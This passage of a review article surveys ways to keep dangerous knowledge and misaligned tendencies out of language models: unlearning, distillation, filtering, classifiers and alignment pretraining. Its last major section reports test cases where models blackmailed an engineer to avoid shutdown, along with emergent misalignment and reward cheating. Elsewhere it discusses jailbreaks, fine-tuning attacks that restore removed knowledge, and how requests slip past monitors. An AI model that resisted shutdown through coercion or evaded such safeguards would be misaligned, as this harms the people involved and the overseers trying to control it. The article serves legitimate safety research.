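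Damaging the model more made the removal more resistant to further training, but the model then took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. This saves computation only for a developer who would otherwise retrain, and for a leading model it would still add a huge amount to the original training run. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning step with very little extra computation.

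The evidence is weaker for anything resembling dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but it lost about five points on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues used a mild *α* of 0.25 for this test. At 0.6, which they had used to compare methods on language and arithmetic, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, no better than guessing.

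They attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 300 million tokens. That is 0.015% of the number used in Gemma's original training, whereas the small models needed roughly 20% to 35% of theirs at the same setting. A company with the original corpus could do much more repair, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

#### Specialised students

The Frontier Model Forum's example of a model specialised in medical diagnosis uses distillation differently, because the teacher can keep all its knowledge. The developer limits what the student learns by choosing the questions on which it copies the teacher, which in effect filters the teacher's answers. This should be easier than filtering internet data, because the developer decides what to ask.

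But it has the same weakness with dual-use subjects, because a student that learns to diagnose infectious diseases will also learn a good deal about pathogens. The student also has to start without the dangerous knowledge. If a developer saves money by starting with an ordinary pretrained model and training it to answer only medical questions, the model's knowledge of other subjects may survive, as the Korean did.

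#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Choosing harmless questions may not be enough, even when the answers also look harmless. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a language model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

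The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result for a student that starts with the same weights the teacher had before it was changed. A small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any input, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's and generally moves them closer. If the student starts with different weights, there is no guarantee about which way training on those outputs will move them.

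An owl preference is a trait, not an ability, but the researchers saw a similar effect with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same initial weights learned to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise, and could then recognise more than half of a set of real digits.

For capability limitation, the danger is greatest when a developer distils a fully knowledgeable teacher into a student with the same ancestry. Starting the student from random weights should avoid it, and the randomly initialised students in Lee and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of having inherited Korean. UNDO is in between, because its student keeps a shrunken version of the teacher's weights. Its resistance to relearning grew as *α* rose, which fits the idea that a student inherits more from a closely related teacher,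 but the remains of the old weights could explain this on their own. The owl and digit experiments give little idea of how much specialist biology could pass this way.

### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can combine filtering with active suppression during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL did this to remove medicine while keeping biology, the same subjects Rathi and Radford used. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They then pretrained the model as usual on the remaining pages, except that after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages.

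Gradient ascent tends to badly damage a finished model, but here it worked better than six more elaborate objectives in tests on the smallest model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that suppression steps and ordinary training steps complement each other, with suppression opposing medical predictions while ordinary training keeps supporting useful predictions elsewhere.

The two kinds of step needed separate records of recent gradients, which training algorithms use to smooth each update. When the steps shared a record, suppression looked far stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack, and the model became much worse at biology. Separate records avoided most of this damage.

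Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by counting how many tokens of further training on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The table shows their largest models, with 1.03 billion weights. The other columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to questions, before any attack.

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Extra loss, medicine | Extra loss, biology | Extra loss, general questions |
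|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

DETER took just over 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone. The DETER model was about a third further behind on biology than the filtered model, and somewhat worse on general questions. These losses were modest compared with TAR's, and the damage to biology was smaller than with token filtering or RMU. DETER adds only about 2% more training steps.

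DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 4, 13.5 and 20 times in the larger models. This is encouraging, but the settings changed slightly for the largest model, and part of the growth came from filtering becoming a little easier to undo. Each model had trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger ones had seen far more text. As a share of that text, the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER was about 0.017% for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest.

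DETER's advantage also depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi continued their attacks on the two largest models well beyond the point in the table. On medical questions, DETER still did better than document filtering at the end, but token filtering had caught up. The comparison with token filtering may also depend on the set-up. Rathi and Radford's results, from a model with 1.8 billion weights, imply that token removal was nearly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, compared with about twice as hard in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

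A developer would also have to decide when to begin suppression. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. In the model with 521 million weights, an early start kept about 85% of the resistance of a late one and caused about 30% less extra loss on biology questions. Classifier mistakes matter more than in ordinary filtering, because the model trains against a harmless page that ends up in the suppression set, whereas filtering would only leave the page out.

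Even after the twentyfold improvement, attacking a model of this size would cost a few cents at the rates Maiwald and colleagues used for protein models. Training 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 13 million billion operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. A much larger model would cost more to attack, but Glarou and Jaggi's experiments stop at a billion weights. They also use medicine, for which anyone can download the training text.

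## Is removing knowledge worth its cost when models can search and reason?

All the methods described so far are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. But a model can also find information with a search tool, read it in a document that a user adds to the prompt, or work it out from related facts. If it can do these things well enough, removing dangerous knowledge may take away much of its useful knowledge of biology and chemistry while adding little safety.

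Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, made this argument in January 2026, in a post explaining why the company didn't think filtering was the right safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged its main attraction, which is that a model without dangerous knowledge couldn't help an attacker even after a jailbreak or the theft of its weights. The case against filtering has four premises:

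1. Filtering out only text directly about these weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do.
2. Filtering broadly enough to make models truly unhelpful would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that they would be much less useful for science.
3. Models increasingly do their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training, so filtering will protect less over time. Anthropic tried to filter for this too, but Wei said it didn't give enough assurance.
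4. Classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs protect well, work for many kinds of threat, and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

### How much narrow filtering removes

Wei's post gave no figures, and Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind it. Deep Ignorance's lead author, Kyle O'Brien, replied by asking whether the filter was a simple list of words or had several stages, and how much dangerous abilities fell compared with harmless ones in neighbouring subjects. He asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless text on related subjects, as his own team had, and whether the tests were textbook questions or longer tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

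Published results partly support the first premise. In Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, the filtered model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on weapons-related questions. Broader filters had larger effects in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, who filtered out all of medicine.

OpenAI had a more discouraging result with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The company removed weapons-related text with a filter reused from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. They concluded that filtering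 "did not lead to easy wins".

This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model trained on half a dataset can still learn a fact from the documents that remain. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their performance in biology. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it. They conclude from the research as a whole that filtering out an entire field of science gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. That supports Wei's view of narrow filtering, but it also means that the case for filtering depends heavily on the drawbacks of filtering broadly.

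### The cost to science

Chen and colleagues removed a third of their model's above-chance performance on weapons questions without significantly harming its performance in other subjects, but their result doesn't show how much removing the rest would reduce performance elsewhere. Stricter filtering mainly reduced performance in harmless chemistry and biology.

Methods that act on a finished model cause similar damage. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. REX moves dangerous knowledge into sub-networks that the developer can delete. After deletion, the models kept more than 91% of their original scores on three general tests, and most of the loss was in subjects adjacent to the removed one. Google's Gemma 4 scored almost the same on these adjacent subjects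 whether hazardous biology was removed with REX (59.8%) or with the unlearning method RMU (60.4%). Since the two methods work very differently, the damage probably comes from the overlap between the subjects, although this is only one comparison.

A general exam can easily miss such damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for it by taking keywords from the texts that an unlearning method targets and using them to write questions about neighbouring subjects. It also uses an automated search to find other questions that the altered model answers badly. A developer could test a filtered model the same way before deciding whether the loss to scientists was acceptable.

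In response to the second premise, O'Brien argues that most people would never notice the loss. On this view, relatively few scientists benefit from the sensitive knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could use the branching method described earlier to offer a filtered model to everyone and a version with the missing knowledge to registered biologists. O'Brien suggested that the filtered model might serve more than 99% of users and still be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.

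These figures are guesses, and the number of users is a poor measure of what science would lose. A few hundred virologists could account for much of a model's value to medicine. Registration would give the best-known laboratories access, but might shut out a student or a small company working on the same problem. Wei's post assumes a developer must choose between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. A developer willing to maintain both would still avoid much of the loss to science.

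### Looking up the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use dangerous information that they had never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers collected for WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were meant to know the answers without the abstracts, while non-experts were meant to find the questions hard without the abstracts and trivial with them. The models answered the questions both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

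The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read, so anyone who could find the right paper could supply what was missing. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, worked better here. Models treated with it, including filtered ones, resisted answering correctly even when the text they were given contained the answer.

But none of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract. So combining filtering with circuit breaking could help a company that hosts its model and doesn't let users fine-tune it, but it wouldn't stop a determined user of an open-weight model. It would also hinder scientists more than filtering alone. A virologist can give a filtered model a paper and ask about it, but not if circuit breaking stops the model from processing the paper.

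The open-book test made lookup very easy, because the researchers had already found the right document and its abstract contained the answer. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to know what to search for, judge which sources to trust, combine them, and work out why an experiment had failed. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their field more effectively than non-experts, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no study that had directly compared large models with and without knowledge of a subject on complex, realistic tasks where both could search.

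Research on ordinary scientific questions gives some idea of what such a study might find. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, with and without access to research literature. Gemma 4's average score rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another, mostly because it made fewer serious errors. GPT-5.4, a more capable model from OpenAI, gained much less. Search therefore made up for some of Gemma 4's missing knowledge, but it still did worse than the top four models. But Gemma 4 is a smaller model, not a filtered one, so it may have lagged because it reasons less well.

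How much a model gains from lookup depends strongly on its general ability. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) studied this in models with up to 7 billion weights, about the size of those in Deep Ignorance. The largest could answer 18.5% of the questions without help. Giving it passages from an imperfect search system raised its accuracy by 8.0 percentage points on the questions it hadn't known, but lowered it by 51.2 points on those it had. The overall effect was

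0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 percentage points.

Irrelevant text hurt the model's performance more than useful text helped it. Even when the search always found the right passage, the net gain was only 4.2 points. A developer relying on experiments with models this small could easily underestimate what a leading model can do with a search engine.

A lack of stored facts could even make a model better at research. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models whose pretraining suppressed their recall of facts, giving both the same tool for searching Wikipedia. The models with suppressed recall were better at deciding when to search and at using what they found. Encyclopaedia questions are much simpler than laboratory work, but the result counts against the hope that a model that lacks facts will also be bad at research.

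OpenAI had also found that web browsing substantially improved results on its biological risk tests, so when Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it to use a browser. The model became very good at written questions that called for biological expertise, but it still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task. So in mid-2025, some practical skills were still hard to acquire from documents. Models have improved a great deal since then, and that difficulty may no longer protect anyone.

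O'Brien and colleagues originally worried little about models looking up dangerous information, partly because they thought a person could find it with the same search engine, so the model would add little. O'Brien has since called this a failure of foresight that came from thinking about the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was using a group of Claude agents to run experiments day and night, and found them a tremendous help despite already knowing how to code. An agent that reads hundreds of papers, plans the work and corrects its own mistakes gives an attacker far more help than a list of search results.

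### Working out what the training data left out

A capable model might not need to look up everything that was removed. One participant in the discussion of Wei's post observed that people originally discovered every dangerous technique from more basic knowledge. A sufficiently intelligent model could therefore, in principle, rediscover these techniques. In practice, this depends on how much today's models can infer from the knowledge that remains after filtering.

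*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this possibility. In its best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and five unnamed ones, identified only by codes such as "City 50337". No single statement revealed which city that was, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 statements for each unnamed city, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people ate there. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so someone reading its output could not have seen how it reached the answer.

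In other experiments, models had to infer how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or work out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve. But performance was unreliable, especially when small models had to learn complex structures, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

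These tasks are also easier than reconstructing a dangerous procedure. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with an unfamiliar label. It also had thousands of consistent clues about a single fact, whereas a filtered corpus might contain only a few scattered hints about a missing laboratory step. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether small models taught arithmetic without zero could solve problems that required it. The models, which had the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, had difficulty with even this simple step, though training on ordinary language helped. Evidence from such models is weak evidence about the limits of current systems, but the experiment shows that inventing a missing concept can be much harder than identifying a familiar one.

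*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, after unlearning, models often revealed removed facts more readily when a question took several steps than when it asked for the fact directly. In a hypothetical example, a model that no longer names a country's capital might still name the river that runs through that capital. The researchers think that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves related knowledge intact. But the fact may still be in the weights too, since unlearning usually leaves much of its target there. The result is therefore a good reason to test unlearned models with indirect questions, but poor evidence that a model could rebuild a fact it had never learned.

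#### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The most striking evidence about general ability comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, say that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing security flaws.

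An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. It also found flaws that nobody had known about, working in an isolated environment with no internet access. It can't have looked these up, and no filter could have removed them from its training data. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding it took ordinary programming knowledge, applied with unusual care, to see that a program failed to check one end of a range and that very large numbers could wrap around and make an apparently impossible condition true.

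Wei's worry about broad filtering, then, seems justified for hacking. A developer who removed every text on attacking computers would still have a model that understood code, and few developers would give up coding ability. But although the model was "not explicitly trained", its training data could have included a great deal about security, so we can't tell from Carlini and colleagues' account how well a model without that material would have done. Casper and colleagues list as an open question how filtering affects offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defence.

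The lesson may not fully apply to biology. A model can test an idea about software in seconds by running the program, whereas many facts about pathogens come only from laboratory experiments. A model can't use general reasoning to work out the result of an experiment it has never read about. Filtering should therefore protect better against dangerous tasks that depend on obscure experimental facts than against those that depend on skill, provided the model can't look those facts up.

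### Are classifiers a better safeguard?

Anthropic's alternative to filtering is a set of classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any question. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. An updated version was about as robust in tests with synthetic prompts and increased refusals by only 0.38%.

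Wei's claim about adaptability is also convincing. If attackers discover a new trick, a company can retrain a classifier and install it without changing the main model, whereas correcting a mistake in a pretraining filter could require retraining the whole model.

But classifiers make mistakes too, and some of these affect the same legitimate users who would lose out from filtering. Claude Fable 5 is a public model with safeguards against hacking. When its security classifiers flag a request, the request goes to an older and weaker model. Anthropic described breaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". When it released Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and said that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. It reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of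 a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Both safeguards can therefore burden scientists, but a company can lift the burden more easily with a classifier. It can relax a classifier for a trusted customer at once, whereas supplying missing knowledge requires another version of the model or access to suitable documents. O'Brien objected to generalising from Wei's argument mainly because classifiers can't protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without them.

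### Does a good monitor make filtering redundant?

Another participant in the discussion argued that developers wouldn't need even a perfect filter, one that removes all dangerous knowledge, leaves everything else intact and resists every attempt at fine-tuning. The model could still find the knowledge with a search tool, so the developer would have to train it not to misuse its tools or monitor how it uses them. But a training method or monitor good enough to stop a model without the knowledge from misusing search would also stop a model with the knowledge from giving dangerous answers.

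The argument is sound if the monitor never fails, or if lookup makes an ignorant model exactly as dangerous as a knowledgeable one. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that an attacker makes one request:

chance of successful misuse = *q* × *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the request gets past the monitor, and *k* is the chance that the model can then give real help, using any tools it has. Removing knowledge lowers *k*, so the benefit is

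reduction in misuse = *q* × (*k*<sub>full</sub> − *k*<sub>limited</sub>)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests, and that a model with full knowledge could help with 80% of the missed requests, while a limited model with a search tool could help with 40%. Removing the knowledge cuts the chance that a dangerous request succeeds from 4% to 2%. If better search raised the limited model's figure to 80%, the benefit would disappear. With no monitor, every request gets through (*q* = 1) and removal cuts the chance from 80% to 40%, a reduction 20 times as large.

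This explains why the same evidence can lead to different decisions. If a company already has a very good monitor, filtering adds little protection but does just as much damage to the model's abilities in biology and chemistry. The company could reasonably decide, as Wei did, that filtering isn't worth the damage. The developer of an open-weight model gets the full benefit of removal, but only until someone fine-tunes the model or gives it the missing material.

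An average failure rate can make a monitor look safer than it is. One monitor might miss 5% of requests at random, while another stops nearly everything until someone finds a universal jailbreak. After that, *q* is close to 1 for every request that attacker makes, and the model's lack of knowledge may be the only obstacle left. The same is true if someone steals the weights. Filtering is therefore most useful when the other safeguards fail completely, and a company should value it according to how likely it thinks such a failure is.

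Rathi and Radford's point that missing knowledge makes a model easier to monitor also applies to search. A model that lacks a crucial fact has to search for it and open documents, and the company can watch each step, whereas a model trained on that fact might reveal it in one sentence. The company can also control what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in databases that a filtered model can consult only when it is working for a trusted user. This uses the weakness they found in their open-book test to serve scientists without training a second model. The approach fails if other users can paste the same papers into the prompt, so the company would still have to monitor what they supply.

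One participant asked whether Anthropic was holding filtering to a higher standard than other safeguards. In the post, Wei judged filtering by whether it could make a model truly unhelpful with these weapons, which is the right test for a safeguard that has to work alone. When filtering is one of several safeguards, it only needs to stop some attacks the others would miss, without unacceptable drawbacks. Chen and colleagues' filter might pass that easier test.

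O'Brien later went further, warning that filtering is not enough for open-weight models and predicting that even aggressive filtering will work only for a time as models become more capable. A robust solution would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard against lookup that still works once an attacker has tampered with the model. O'Brien thinks this problem needs new science, not just larger versions of known techniques, and urges open-weight developers to invest in it immediately.

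## Can these methods stop a model from pursuing harmful aims of its own?

In the cases discussed so far, the danger comes from a user who wants help with something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of capability limitation also covers a model that pursues harmful objectives by itself. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers didn't intend.

To do harm this way, a model has to be both able and inclined to do it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Anthropic test set in a fictional company, where a model that handles the company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. Any model that can read and write email is able to do this, so a developer can only try to make it less inclined to. But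 breaking into a protected computer system takes specialist skills that a developer might be able to leave out.

The Forum classifies changing a model's inclinations as behavioural alignment, which developers usually pursue through fine-tuning. But some researchers now try to change inclinations by choosing what goes into the pretraining data, as they would to limit an ability.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

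Training data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how real models might deceive their developers. Under the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model learns from such text how AI systems typically behave, and may behave the same way once a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason to expect this. They think a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the characters in the training data matter. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short version of the argument, mentions HAL 9000 and the Terminator as unwelcome role models and suggests adding better ones to the data.

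In May, Euronews (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The evidence for this is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They think safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model without the suspect text to see whether the blackmail stopped.

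### The alignment pretraining experiments

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis more directly by training models from scratch on different data. Geodesic Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Cambridge, England, led the work and released a first draft in December 2025.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. It learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better text in a final stage called midtraining. The main comparison was between four models:

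- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary data.
- For the filtered model, a keyword blocklist removed most text about AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with repeated text from the rest of the corpus.
- A third model learned from the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly when the stakes are high. These made up about 1% of its training data.
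- A fourth received the same proportion of documents about AI systems that behave well in such situations.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. They explained what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it faithful to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article-based questions, so the textbook questions show whether any effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the results before fine-tuning.

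| Share of misaligned choices | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems facing such decisions. The good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it, so they taught the model about both the harmful option and the right response.

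The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not raise it on the textbook questions. Random choice would give 50%, so these figures don't show much overall preference for misbehaviour. The filter also removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not, so the filtered model's improvement can't be attributed specifically to the loss of stories about evil machines.

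The 9% figure also overstates how much the good examples help, because the fourth model's training data drew on an average of about 2,800 documents for each article question, all showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, although a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Each version of the model was also trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

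### How much survives later training

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models in the same way to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This gap was smaller than before fine-tuning but still large.

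After fine-tuning, the model trained on examples of bad behaviour did better than the unfiltered one, which fits poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train away later. Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with abusive text from 4chan.

Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without training a new model from scratch. When the good examples appeared only in an extra stage covering the last 1% of training, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, while filtering lowered it to 48%.

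For the December draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, which used fewer synthetic documents, the researchers also continued fine-tuning the models on harmless multiple-choice and programming questions. The unfiltered model went back to about the rate of misaligned choices it had before safety training, while the filtered model and the one trained on good examples improved. Refusal training similarly leaves dangerous knowledge in place, but here the underlying tendency could be a good one. The final paper reports that good examples in pretraining didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

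Results are less encouraging for larger models and heavier training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on 230,000 bad ones, and used neither set for a third. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. It left out safety training so that the effect of the documents would be easier to see.

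On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversation, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without extra documents. On one test, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour, whether the examples are good or bad, may help a model learn from later training what to avoid.

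Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional stories about admirable AI characters and texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

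The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Even after the improvement, the model attempted blackmail in almost a fifth of trials.

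*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

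Their largest model, with about 110 billion weights, was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. It later followed the charter in 90% of cases where the fair choice of crew was not the cheapest. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

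When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, the documents also had much less effect on a model that answered without reasoning first. Assigning ships' crews is a simple task, and the researchers did only one training run for most settings. Still, 2% of the examples in a real company's fine-tuning data could easily work against the company's intentions.

Geodesic Research has since said that alignment pretraining is not a "one-size-fits-all solution". It now suspects that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and is studying how to prepare a model to withstand that training. It has also moved from pretraining to midtraining, partly because companies find midtraining easier to adopt.

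### Leaving out the knowledge a misaligned model would need

Developers could also try to limit what a misaligned model can do. In their 2025 filtering study, Chen and colleagues proposed leaving out from training data AI research papers that describe effective ways for AI systems to misbehave, such as deceiving people or sabotaging work, and documents that encourage such behaviour. They suggested that this might make models "less capable" of misbehaving and "less inclined" to, but didn't test either claim.

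An earlier post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, argued for a broader filter that would remove text about how models work internally and how researchers detect and counter misaligned ones. Its main argument was that this might make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. A recent experiment supports part of this argument. O'Brien and three colleagues pretrained models without information relevant to subverting safeguards, and the models knew much less about the subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. However, a test of knowledge can't show whether a capable agent trained this way would do less harm.

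Another proposal is to remove offensive hacking skills while keeping ordinary programming ability. Software enforces many of the limits on what an AI agent can do, so an agent that couldn't attack software would have fewer ways to exceed them. Removing these skills would also make the model less useful to human criminals.

The case for this proposal still rests mostly on argument. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against it, because Anthropic attributes that model's hacking skills to general improvements. Removing texts about particular attacks might still slow down a weaker model.

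### What a filter can't leave out

Many of the abilities a misaligned model would need are general ones, such as planning, persuading people and concealing information. A model can learn planning from code and business documents, and persuasion and deceit from novels, history and the news. A developer couldn't remove all of that material and still have a useful assistant. This objection rests on argument rather than direct evidence, but it is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with toxic text, in which filtering did little to prevent bad behaviour that required no precise information.

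A capable model might also work out the missing ideas. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can see for itself that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task if it no longer exists. The article adds that a design is unworkable if its safety depends on nobody writing online that AI is dangerous.

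This is a strong objection to using filtering to limit ability, at least for very capable models. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which concerns what a model treats as normal behaviour for an AI. A model could understand that deception would help it reach a goal and still not be inclined to deceive.

That reply assumes the model's inclinations come largely from the text it was trained on. If reinforcement learning gives a model strong aims of its own, examples of well-behaved machines may have little influence. One commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* draft worried that the method would hide early signs of misalignment without preventing serious misalignment, which might appear only once a model had a real chance to take power. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to test this concern.

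Filtering could also make models worse at safety research. In the discussion of the draft, one author said the team didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The author expected filtered models to understand AI much less well, which would make them less useful for research on misalignment and for advising governments and the public about the risks. The experiments didn't measure this effect, but it seems likely, since a model can't easily help prevent a failure that its training data never described.

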